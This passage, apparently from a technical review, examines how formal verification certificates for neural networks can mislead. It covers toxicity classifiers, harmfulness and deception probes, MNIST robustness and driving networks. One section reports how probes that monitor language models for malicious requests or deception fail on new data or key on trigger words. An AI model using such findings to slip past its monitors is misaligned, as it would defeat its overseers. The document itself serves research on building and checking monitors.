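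These misses are real, and a box around all 10,000 activations includes them, so the verifier could not have certified the single box. (The inference is slightly weaker for the clustered boxes, because HDBSCAN can leave isolated points out of every cluster.) Ordinary testing had therefore found the problem without a proof. It had also found texts that an engineer can read and add to the training data, whereas nobody can convert the verifier's counterexample back into a sentence.

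Even a classifier that never missed a toxic text would probably fail this test. Suppose that 768 coordinates vary independently and contribute equally to the classifier's score, and that the box extends four standard deviations either side of the mean, which is about the range that 10,000 draws from a bell curve would cover. At the worst corner, the score is 4 × √768, or about 111, standard deviations below its average. No real text would come near that point. Actual weights are uneven, so the true distance is smaller, but a large box in hundreds of dimensions is likely to contain a counterexample even if the classifier has no exploitable weakness.

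### What the mixture percentages measure

The mixtures avoid the corner problem because they give remote points almost no weight, but their guarantee no longer covers every point. A certificate of 90% means 90% of the fitted distribution is above the threshold, and an attacker does not draw messages at random from that distribution.

BERT's mixture has a single cloud, so its certificate depends only on the mean and spread of the toxic texts' totals. The 55% figure corresponds to a mean about 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold. In the test, however, the classifier caught 86 of 100 toxic texts. The real totals may not follow a bell curve, or the 100 test texts may have been easier than the rest. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would give their actual detection rate without assuming a bell curve.

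GPT-2 had the highest certificate at the optimal thresholds, even though it was the worst at telling toxic from benign text. Its AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random benign one, was 0.82, compared with 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama. One reason is that the certificate doesn't take benign texts into account, so more false alarms cannot lower it.

Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raises its certificate from 55% to 100% without changing its weights or scores. The classifier catches the 14 toxic test texts it had missed, but it now flags 59 of the 100 benign texts instead of 6, and its precision falls from 93% to 63%. Kezins and colleagues call the lower threshold "extremely conservative" and report its precision, but a reader who saw only the certificates would think the classifier had become much safer.

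The 100% figure is rounded, since at least one of the toxic texts used to fit the mixture scored 0.070, which is below both thresholds.

### The case for the method

The method is exact for boxes, needs one short calculation per box, and works on a finished classifier without retraining. The whole project, including training, took about four GPU hours, and an auditor could repeat it and get the same answers. A successful box certificate would rule out misses inside the box that red-teaming had not found. Kezins and colleagues also deserve credit for testing their regions on held-out text, since a proof over a region is hard to use if the region's coverage is unknown.

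They acknowledge several limits. Toxic texts define the regions, so the certificates don't cover kinds of harm missing from the collection, such as instructions for weapons. Boxes fit poorly in high dimensions. Llama's activations have too many entries for the more detailed mixtures, so the team had to ignore correlations between entries. The proof also leaves out the encoder, which may be the most serious limit for a guardrail, because attackers change the text and the encoder determines the resulting activation.

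Verifying smaller regions is more promising. A box around one dangerous request and its paraphrases could pass verification, as many of the boxes for medical queries did, and engineers could inspect the sentences that define it. They would still need evidence that other sentences in the box belong there.

### What harmfulness probes respond to

None of this establishes whether the classifier's direction in activation space corresponds to harm or to something that accompanies harm in the training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect malicious requests. They trained each probe on one set of malicious requests and one set of ordinary instructions. A probe on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it correctly classified 98.8% of held-out requests from the same sets, but only 7.5% of those in HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. The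 corresponding probe on the larger Gemma-3-27b-it scored 0.0% on HarmBench.

The team trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, to see how much the probes depended on the network. Most of these classifiers reached more than 95% accuracy on familiar data. The team then had another model replace the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Gemma probe still labelled about three-quarters of the harmless HarmBench rewrites as malicious. When the team rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 90.5%. The probe had learned certain trigger words and the style of the malicious requests in its training data.

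If a verifier had certified the Gemma probe over a region around its malicious training requests, that region could cover at most 7.5% of HarmBench, because every request the probe misses would have to fall outside it. This limit comes entirely from running the probe on labelled requests, and verification could not have revealed it. Adding the missed requests to the region would make verification fail, but someone would have to find them first.

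Wang and colleagues plotted the activations and found that malicious requests and their harmless rewrites form the same cluster. A region around the malicious requests would probably include many of the rewrites too. That would be a purity failure, and the certificate would guarantee false alarms on those rewrites.

When the team asked Gemma-3-4b-it itself whether each HarmBench request was harmful, it answered correctly 98.5% of the time.

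Newer work is more encouraging. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which pairs safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, with similarly worded dangerous ones. On question types left out of training, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they relied on more than vocabulary. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, their advantage over the text classifier fell from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of requests that only sounded harmful.

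The thresholds did not transfer either. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest questions caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench. A certificate over a region of XSTest activations would remain valid despite the decline.

Tsatsos also found a case where a certificate could stop applying while the probe still worked. When developers trained a base model further, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The old probe still did about as well on the new model, with its AUC on XSTest changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. But a region fitted to the old model's activations may no longer contain the new model's, and a team relying on that region would then have to build and verify another.

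Deception probes can similarly rely on the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and applied it to three other kinds of deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUC was 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained directly on each new dataset reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, so the information was present, but the original probe used a direction that did not generalize to them. The team could find better directions by checking performance on the new data. A language model given descriptions of the candidate directions, but not the new data, recovered 78% of the possible improvement on one hard dataset and 25% on the other.

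No one could have made that choice from a region certificate, because two probes may both flag every activation in a region of role-playing deception while only one of them detects insider trading.

Other attempts to improve generalisation also depend on testing probes on unfamiliar data. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) derived directions from contrasting character prompts, and probes using these directions did better across ten datasets than probes on raw activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that telling the model to classify the input makes malicious requests easier to separate, though the effect depends little on which criterion the instruction names. The gain is useful for a monitor but is weak evidence that the probe detects harm in particular. Keywords also still mislead probes. In *Segment-Level Coherence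 for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), most of the probes tested misclassified talk about game strategy as real harmful intent.

### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A monitor for toxic messages can work even if the rest of the network does not use the direction it reads, because toxicity is a property of the text. Truthfulness and deception, however, concern the network's own behaviour, which engineers may want to change by altering the same direction that the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that even a highly accurate probe may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the concept, that later layers may never use what the probe reads, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise.

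Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by intervening on the model's activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed an instruction to answer factual questions wrongly. They broke the activations into thousands of simpler features and ranked these by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. When the team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the differences were smaller, with 12%, 8.5% and 1% of answers changing,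 respectively.

A direction that predicts a behaviour significantly better than chance may not affect that behaviour. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, significantly better than chance, did not change what the model did. Removing one with a score of 0.710 also had no effect, but removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points.

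Such null results need care, because removing a direction may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that contains the same fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first number, deleting that number disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. In small networks that tracked brackets and other simple patterns, new probes recovered the original accuracy after the deletion in every case Jiang checked. A stricter test deletes directions one at a time until no linear probe does better than chance. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%.

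A region certificate could not have shown any of these differences, because the verification query leaves out the layers after the probe. In Jiang's example, a probe that reads the first number and one that reads the second could both pass verification over the same box around (1, 1). Both proofs would be correct regardless of which number, if either, the rest of the network used.

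## A certified digit classifier that human labellers contradicted

A region of pixel space is easier to check than a region of activation space, because every point in it is a picture that people can look at. Nobody can read a point in activation space, so the toxicity studies could only compare their regions with texts the researchers already had. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compared a certificate with human judgement of images. The certificate covered a complete image classifier, starting from the pixels, instead of a probe.

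The classifier sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on a 28 × 28 grid. Each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Zhang and colleagues, who trained the classifier in 2019, proved that it classifies 87% of the test digits correctly and would still classify them correctly if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. In other words, these digits have a certified radius of at least 0.4 per pixel.

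### Redrawing digits within the limit

The automated procedure starts with a test image, say a 1, and a target digit that resembles it, such as a 7 or a 4. A program rotates, shifts and resizes the training images of the target digit and picks the result closest to the 1. It then changes the value of each pixel in the 1 by at most 0.4 to bring it closer to that image. The program doesn't use the classifier, so the same altered images can test any model. The team made 100 images this way, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

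Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original. People labelled unaltered digits reliably and were unanimous on 98 out of 100. At the 0.4 limit, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%. These figures may be off by several points, because an earlier paper by the same five researchers gives the automated rate at 0.3 as 21% in a table and 14% in the text (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*).

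The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automated images. Its labels matched people's on 60% of those images according to the 2020 paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the handmade images, they matched only 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. A classifier that always kept the original label would have scored about the same, because people still read the original digit in roughly 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones.

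### Why the proof was valid and the answer wrong

Suppose the classifier has a certificate for an image of a 3, and someone finds an image within the certified region that people read as a 5. The classifier must output 3 for that image, because the proof covers every image in the region. The proof is correct, but the purity premise is false because the region crosses the true boundary between 3s and 5s. Any classifier that outputs 3 throughout the region will get the 5 wrong. A more powerful verifier would not help, since a classifier that recognised the 5 would fail verification. The misclassified image can also have its own certificate, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

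The 87% figure probably far overstates how often the classifier agrees with people everywhere within 0.4 of a test digit. If 88% of all test digits have a neighbour within that distance that people read differently, at least 75% have both a certificate and such a neighbour (87 + 88 − 100). The classifier could then agree with people throughout the region for at most 25% of digits. The estimate is rough because it relies on 50 handmade images.

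A classifier with this fault is easy to build. Jacobsen and colleagues describe one that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes of up to 0.4 rarely affect the result. If someone dims the stroke of a 1 to 0.6 and adds the missing strokes of a 4 at 0.4, a person would probably see a 4 in two shades of grey, but the thresholding erases the added strokes and restores the original 1.

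Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test set contains no such faint, in-between digits. Two regions with a limit of 0.4 overlap only if the images at their centres differ by at most 0.8 at every pixel. Two different digits nearly always have a pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so their regions rarely overlap and a classifier can keep one label throughout each.

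Tramèr and colleagues also show how a classifier can be both accurate and too robust. In their simplified model, the true label is the sign of a number that is always −0.5 or 0.5. A second number, always −1 or 1, has the same sign in nearly all the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate and withstands any change of up to 0.99, but a change of slightly more than 0.5 to the first number reverses the true label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a feature of this kind. It helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

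### Too sensitive or too invariant

Suppose a vertical line divides a sheet of paper, every point to its left is a 3, and every point to its right is a 5. A dot lies 2 cm to the left of the line. If the classifier places its boundary only 1 cm from the dot, it labels some nearby 3s as 5s. This is excessive sensitivity, the fault that most robustness research tries to remove. If the classifier must instead output 3 everywhere within 3 cm of the dot, that region crosses the line, so it labels some 5s as 3s. This is excessive invariance.

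A circle of just under 2 cm avoids the 5s, but it does not protect a 3 that is 10 cm to the left of the dot. No single radius prevents both faults. Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. They then added random noise of the same size to the original, and the difference was imperceptible. A ball around the original that is large enough to include the noisy image also includes the pineapple image.

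The two-number linear probe from earlier, with the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5, gives the same score however far the activation moves along (4, −3). A linear probe that reads 400 numbers has 399 independent directions like this, and it will miss any change in the concept that happens only along them. Jacobsen and colleagues built an example in which a classifier separated two concentric spheres while ignoring 10 of the 500 coordinates. It was almost 100% accurate on test points, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

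The 2020 experiments suggest that training for robustness makes excessive invariance worse. Networks trained to resist larger changes matched people's labels less often on the altered digits, and even limits below 0.1 measurably reduced the match. On the 37 automatically generated images that had changed people's reading at a limit of 0.4, an ordinary network matched people's labels 51% of the time. A network called Binary-ABS, which had kept the correct label in 60% of conventional attacks of that size, matched them only 8% of the time. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but the robust networks still did worse than the ordinary one.

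### Why a better distance is hard to build

One apparent solution is to replace pixel distance with a measure that puts a thick 3 close to a thin 3 and a 5 far from both. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input with a different label. They state in Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

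To see why, suppose we have an aligned distance *d* for digits:

1. Store one labelled example of each digit, ten images in total.
2. For a new image *x*, calculate *d* from *x* to each stored image.
3. One stored image has the same label as *x*, so by alignment it is closer to *x* than the other nine are.
4. Output the label of the closest stored image, which is always correct.

Conversely, given a perfect classifier *f*, we can define the distance between two inputs as 0 if *f* gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, so a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other.

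Training determines where the encoder puts each frame, so distances in activation space are learned and may follow meaning much better than pixel distances do. But if they were aligned with "pedestrian ahead", a team could classify every frame correctly by comparing its activation with those of one stored pedestrian frame and one stored empty frame, and nobody would need to train a probe. So a team can't assume alignment just because its distance comes from a trained network.

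The lemma concerns a distance that ranks all inputs correctly, so it doesn't rule out pure regions. A ball around one frame is pure if its radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest frame with a different label. At 0.3, 74% of the handmade alterations did not change how people read the digits, even though someone had deliberately redrawn them. Knowledge from outside the network, such as a known limit on a camera's electrical noise, can also support a region.

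### Smaller limits and newer models

Researchers continued to use large limits on MNIST after the 2020 result, although a defender of certification could fairly say that the result shows only that Zhang and colleagues' limit of 0.4 was too large. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reviews comparisons at up to 0.4, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports 97% certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.25, which is enough to change 20 pixels by half their range. Any new classifier with a 0.4 certificate for one of the successfully altered test digits must fail on the altered version, whatever its training method, because the failure follows from the certificate alone.

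Smaller limits reduce the problem but don't always remove it. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that the most robust network of the time got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled them, and the team used the labels to judge that 727 were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the human labellers gave the same label as the network. The attack had turned these images into recognisable pictures of something else, and a network with a certificate for the original photographs would have had to contradict those labellers. These images make up less than 3% of the test set, far below the rate for handmade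 digits at a limit of 0.4.

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that a network became fairly robust to both kinds of altered image when it trained on them simultaneously. People had to label the images for this training because the earlier algorithm for generating them often got the labels wrong. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is still unknown whether resistance to small changes helps with large changes that should alter the answer.

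Robust training also brings a network's concepts closer to human ones, a benefit that the 2020 experiment did not measure. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Random samples from these sets nearly always look like noise, but a few from the most robust networks are recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

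### Perturbation sets meant to respect meaning

Certification research still mostly uses balls around the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) is typical in treating a small enough distance as a guarantee that people won't notice the change. Distances based on large vision networks match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do, but attackers can fool those networks too, as *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes.

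*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how far an image may move towards other classes. The exact version of the measure requires the true labelling function, which nobody has, so the practical version uses 50 training images from each of the other classes. An altered image may move at most halfway towards any of these images. On average, this limit allows most blur and noise but excludes changes that turn one object into another.

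The halfway rule is equivalent to allowing an altered image only when it is at least as close to the original as to every stored image from another class. This is a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses pixel distance, so the set is pure only where that classifier is right. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) similarly uses a reference classifier to determine where the meaning changes, and measures robustness beyond that point as "over-robustness".

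Other methods use a trained model to define the change. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies classifiers over changes in the latent space of an image generator. If the classifier's prediction flips, the generator may have produced an image of a different concept, or the classifier may have made a mistake. The paper's concept flip rate includes both cases.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, specify the change in words. Their method works with CLIP, which maps images and text into one activation space. Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in that space, and the method rotates the part of an image's activation that lies in the plane. A short trigonometric equation gives the exact points where CLIP's answer changes. In their example, the answer stays "gyoza" for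 the first 77% of the rotation and then becomes "samosa". The certificate shows where the answer changes, but people would have to decide whether a dumpling that triangular is still a gyoza.

The guarantee for real images also depends on a budget *δ*, the largest allowed distance between the activation of an image and that of a matching text. Yang and colleagues tried several values of *δ* but did not measure the actual distance. Salvatore and colleagues report that photographs typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with a matching prompt in CLIP. For activations of length 1, this corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.3), or about 1.18. The method certifies an answer only if the answer's lead over each rival label exceeds *δ* times the distance between the two labels' activations. The lead cannot exceed that distance, so the method certifies nothing when *δ* is 1 or more. Correcting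 for the systematic gap between image and text activations might reduce *δ* enough to make the guarantee useful, but Yang and colleagues leave that to future work.

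## A driving network whose safety proof depends on a learned road detector

A limit on pixel changes describes a region around one image, but many safety requirements cover a type of scene. An engineer might want to prove that a car's steering network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as constraints on pixel values, because right bends differ in width, markings, weather and light. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that if engineers could formalise what makes an image classifier correct, they probably wouldn't need a neural network.

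In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that acts as a standby system. It takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow. They trained a probe to recognise right bends and used its output as the condition in the proof.

### Verifying the probe and the last layers together

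The probe and the network's remaining layers take the same activation as input, from a layer close to the network's output. The verifier can therefore start at that layer and search for an activation that gives both a positive probe output and a waypoint far to the left. This skips most of the network, which can have millions of neurons, without weakening the proof. Every image produces some activation at that layer, so if no activation gives both results, no image can.

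Many vectors satisfy both conditions but come from no image. Searching over every possible grid of pixels doesn't solve this problem, because the solver then always finds counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without texture. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a region from the training activations. They bounded it by the lowest and highest output of each neuron and, where those bounds were too loose, also by the smallest and largest difference between the outputs of neighbouring neurons.

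A made-up example shows why the differences matter. Suppose the late layer has two neurons with outputs *u* and *v*. The steering output is 3*u* − 2*v*, negative values steer left, and anything below −0.9 counts as far left. The probe reports a right bend when *u* + *v* is above 0.9. If both outputs lay between 0 and 1 in training, the solver finds a counterexample at (0, 1), where the probe reports a right bend and the steering output is −2. But suppose *v* also never exceeded *u* by more than 0.5 in training. Adding this limit excludes (0, 1) and keeps the steering output above −0.8 wherever the probe reports a right bend, so the proof succeeds.

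### Monitoring the region while the car drives

The proof covers only activations in the region, so the car needs a runtime monitor to detect any outside it. The monitor compares each frame's activation with the recorded limits and raises a warning if the activation falls outside any of them. This checks, without labels, whether each frame meets the proof's assumption. The toxicity researchers could only estimate from held-out texts how often that assumption held.

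The monitor can't check whether the probe is right about the road. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that the ground truth is unavailable while a perception system is running. A monitor can only look for indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between sensors or implausible changes from one frame to the next.

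False warnings could also be a problem. A layer with 100 neurons has 398 limits, two for each neuron and two for each of the 99 differences between neighbouring neurons. With 10,000 independent training images, the calculation used for the toxicity boxes implies that up to 4% of ordinary frames would trigger a warning, which could mean one every 2.5 seconds at ten frames per second. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes monitors with wider limits, which provably give no warning for any input sufficiently similar to a training image. However, wider limits also make the region larger and the safety proof harder.

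When the monitor flags a genuine road scene, engineers can enlarge the region to include it, but they then need a new proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse parts of the old one. In one example, outputs from −10 to 10 are safe, and the old proof shows that the network's outputs lie between 1 and 8. The new inputs are within 0.02 of old ones and the network's Lipschitz constant is 100, so the outputs change by at most 2. They therefore stay between −1 and 10, which is within the safe range. For a one-tenth-scale car that followed a lane by camera, the new proof took as little as 0.16% of the time the original took.

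This doesn't update the evidence about the probe. A scene that triggered the monitor differs in some way from the probe's training images, so someone still has to label it and check the probe's answer.

### What the team could and could not prove

Using images from a segment of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the probe reports a right bend and the activation is in the region. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the main reason.

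The property may also be too strict. Bends vary continuously, so some roads just inside the probe's boundary barely bend, and steering almost straight is correct on them. Even a perfect network would fail unless the gentlest bend that counts as a bend requires a larger steering angle than the largest that counts as straight. The far-left property has a wide gap between these two angles. A third possibility is that the region contains violations that no image produces. In the two-neuron example, the activation (0.5, 0.7) is classified as positive by the probe and produces a steering output of 0.1, but the solver can't determine whether any road scene leads to that activation.

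The team could not get a usable probe for some concepts. A probe for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The team attributes this to the network reducing an image to a waypoint and discarding, by its late layers, information unrelated to that output. Attaching the probe to an earlier layer might help, but the solver would then have to handle more of the network.

The failed probe is itself a useful warning. If the late layer contains no information about adjacent traffic, the waypoint can't depend on that traffic, and the network may steer towards an occupied lane as readily as an empty one. Cheng and colleagues expected more data or a deliberate search to produce a counterexample.

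The same loss of information casts doubt on the right-bend probe. If the late layer keeps mostly what determines the waypoint, the probe may be detecting which way the network is about to steer rather than which way the road bends. The theorem would then show little more than that the network doesn't steer far left when it is about to steer right. Suppose a strip of fresh tar makes a right bend look like a left one, and the resulting activation is (0, 0.5) in the two-neuron example. The steering output is −1, which is far left, but *u* + *v* is only 0.5, so the probe detects no right bend and the proof doesn't apply. The activation is also within every training limit, so the monitor raises no alarm. To find out how often this happens, a team would have to measure how often the probe misses right bends on images where the network steers wrongly.

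### Perfect generalisation and the 1 − γ guarantee

Cheng and colleagues assume what they call "perfect generalization" so that they can infer what the road is like from the probe's answer. They require the probe to classify every training image correctly, and then assume that it classifies every other input correctly too. Success on the training images is weak evidence for this. For instance, the Gemma probe for malicious requests did well on familiar collections but missed most of HarmBench.

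If the assumption fails, the team claims only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all inputs that show a right bend but get a no from the probe. This guarantee requires the network's output to be safe for every training image the probe misses.

Suppose engineers test the probe on 10,000 new images, of which 100 show a right bend, and the probe detects 60 of those. The 40 misses are 0.4% of all images, so the guarantee is 99.6%, even though the proof does not cover 40% of the right bends.

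The 99.6% figure is correct for a random image, but most random images show no right bend and so could not violate the property. An hour of driving at ten frames per second produces 36,000 frames. With the same mix of roads, the probe would miss a right bend in 144 of them.

A probe that always outputs no does almost as well by this measure. It misses all 100 bends, so γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%. The proof is also trivial, because no activation is classified as yes. If right bends made up only one image in 10,000, this useless probe would have a guarantee of 99.99%. A safety engineer needs to know the fraction of right bends the probe misses, which is γ divided by the share of images that show a right bend. That fraction is 40% for the original probe and 100% for the one that always outputs no.

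The condition about missed images adds some evidence, but only from testing. If the network steers safely on all 40 missed bends, its failure rate on such bends is below about 7.2% with 95% confidence. If the probe misses exactly 40% of right bends, these failures occur on less than about 2.9% of all right bends. Testing the network on all 100 bends and finding no failures would limit the overall failure rate to 3.0%, at the same confidence, without any proof.

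### Which of the probe's errors matter

The solver proves that the network doesn't steer far left whenever the probe classifies the road as bending right. The engineer wants that guarantee whenever the road actually bends right. This requires the probe to detect every right bend, because the proof doesn't cover the ones it misses.

False alarms don't create gaps in the proof's coverage. If the probe fires on a straight road, the proof rules out far-left steering there as well. But false alarms can make the proof impossible. The network should steer far left on a sharp left bend, so if the probe fires on that bend, the solver will report correct driving as a violation.

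An engineer can exploit this by lowering the probe's threshold as far as the proof allows. In the two-neuron example, the threshold can drop from 0.9 to 0.7 before the solver finds a far-left output. The proof then also covers any right bend that scores between those values. A probe that accepts every input would reduce γ to zero, but the property would then forbid far-left steering on every road.

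False alarms and misses switch roles when the probe supplies the conclusion. Suppose the team wants to prove that if the network suggests moving into the left lane, that lane is free, and it has a probe for "left lane free". The solver checks that the probe outputs yes for every activation that leads to this suggestion. A false alarm now breaks the argument, because the probe can output yes while a motorcycle is in the lane, and the car can move over without contradicting the proof. Misses only make the proof harder, since the solver reports a violation when the network suggests moving into a free lane for which the probe outputs no. A probe that always outputs yes would pass automatically but be useless, and a figure like 1 − γ would leave out the false alarms.

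### Separate detectors and combined rules

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, address the problem of shared activations by using a detector that takes the image as input. Their example is a car that must decelerate whenever a separate network detects a stop sign. They advise training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. The detector is then less likely to miss a stop sign in the same images where the driving network makes a mistake.

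The drawback is that the solver must handle both networks from the pixels onwards. Xie and colleagues used images of at most 28 × 28 pixels and networks with a few dozen hidden neurons, or about a hundred at most. One property required a classifier to output a class whenever the detector recognised it. The solver proved this for all the traffic-sign networks, a result the team attributes to the low resolution of the images. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. The property would also hold for a detector that never recognised its sign, so the usefulness of these proofs depends on how often the detectors recognise signs that are present.

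In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) test almost the same property as the Audi study, that a controller always turns right if the image indicates a right turn. They compress each image from a driving simulator to eight numbers and draw a region around the compressed images associated with steering right. The solver then checks the controller on the images that a decoder reconstructs from this region. It proved all five properties for two controllers, each in under a second. (In their tables "SAT" means that a property holds, the reverse of the usual convention.) When brightness could vary by up to 50%, one controller failed the right-turn property.

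"Right turn" here means the recorded steering action was to the right. The simulator's autopilot supplied these actions, so they are reasonable evidence about the road. However, one formula in the paper selects images by the controller's own output. Under that definition, the property would nearly require the controller to steer right where it already does. The region also starts from points within two standard deviations of the average, so unusual right turns may fall outside it.

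Other work combines several probes in one rule. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, add concept outputs to trained object detectors and report that monitoring for broken rules can reveal detection errors. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for small image changes that violate rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They have not yet tested this. They note that a violation can come from a wrong concept output as well as a wrong classification, for example when the change turns the sign grey but the probe still outputs red.

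Each extra condition in the "if" part also makes the rule miss more cases. If the probes for "red" and "octagonal" each detect 90% of stop signs and their errors are independent, the rule applies to only 81% of stop signs.

### Later guarantees from the same researchers

*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019), published later the same year by the Audi study's first author, bases its guarantee on labelled images instead of a probe. If training fully succeeds, any new image whose late-layer activation is close enough to that of a training image gets an output within a set tolerance of that image's label. The tolerance allows for human inconsistency, since labelling the centre of the lane twice in the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly gave answers 10 pixels apart. This approach removes γ, but if a right bend produces nearly the same activation as a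 left bend from the training set, the guarantee keeps the output for the right bend within tolerance of the left bend's label.

By 2023 the group had become more cautious. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees". They think the environment is too uncertain for a guarantee of no failures to be feasible in practice. They propose showing instead, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error rate is at most ε, where an error is a disagreement with the ground truth.

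Bensalem and colleagues propose pairing the network with a monitor built from boxes around clusters of past activations. Some boxes represent good decisions and others bad ones, and the monitor accepts or rejects a new decision according to the box its activations fall in. They use the known examples in a box to bound its error rate, and separately estimate how often new inputs will fall in any of the boxes. They leave combining the two results to future work.

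The upper limit on the error rate depends heavily on the amount of labelled data and the formula. With 1,000 fresh labelled examples in a box and no errors, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the suggested tools, gives a limit of 3.9% at 95% confidence, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.3%. A separate limit for each box is more informative than a single error rate for all driving, which could still hide failures on right bends, as 1 − γ did.

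*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also avoids relying on one average. Its limit on perception error varies with the system's state, because perception is often less accurate in some states than in others. The limit is calculated by conformal prediction, which uses errors on labelled examples to find a range that new errors will stay within at a chosen probability. The paper combines this limit with a formal analysis of how the system moves.

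## Image specifications written in words and read by a second model

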